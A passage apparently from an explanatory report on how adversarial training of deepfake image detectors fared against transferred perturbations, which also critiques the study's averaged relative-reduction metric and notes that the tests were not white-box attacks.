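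On the unfamiliar collection, most of this adversarial training made the detectors slightly easier to fool. Using several surrogates partly offset this, but only FPBA training brought the attack success rate below that for undefended detectors in both cases. On unattacked images, the retrained detectors' ability to rank fakes above real images stayed within about one point of the original on FaceForensics++ and improved by two to three points on Celeb-DF-V2.

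The study's second measure, the relative reduction in attack success, sometimes gives the opposite result. For PGD training with several surrogates, success on the unfamiliar collection rose from 53.0% to 55.7% when the design was the same, yet the study reports an average reduction of 14.4%. Averaging relative changes can produce such conflicts. If an attack's success falls from 20% to 10% on one detector and rises from 60% to 80% on another, the average relative change is a reduction of about 8%, although average success has risen from 40% to 45%.

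The researchers made all the test perturbations on the original, undefended detectors and then tried them on the retrained ones, so even the 1.1% does not measure resistance to a white-box attack. An attacker who obtained a retrained detector could compute new perturbations against it, and this kind of attack had already defeated ensemble adversarial training.
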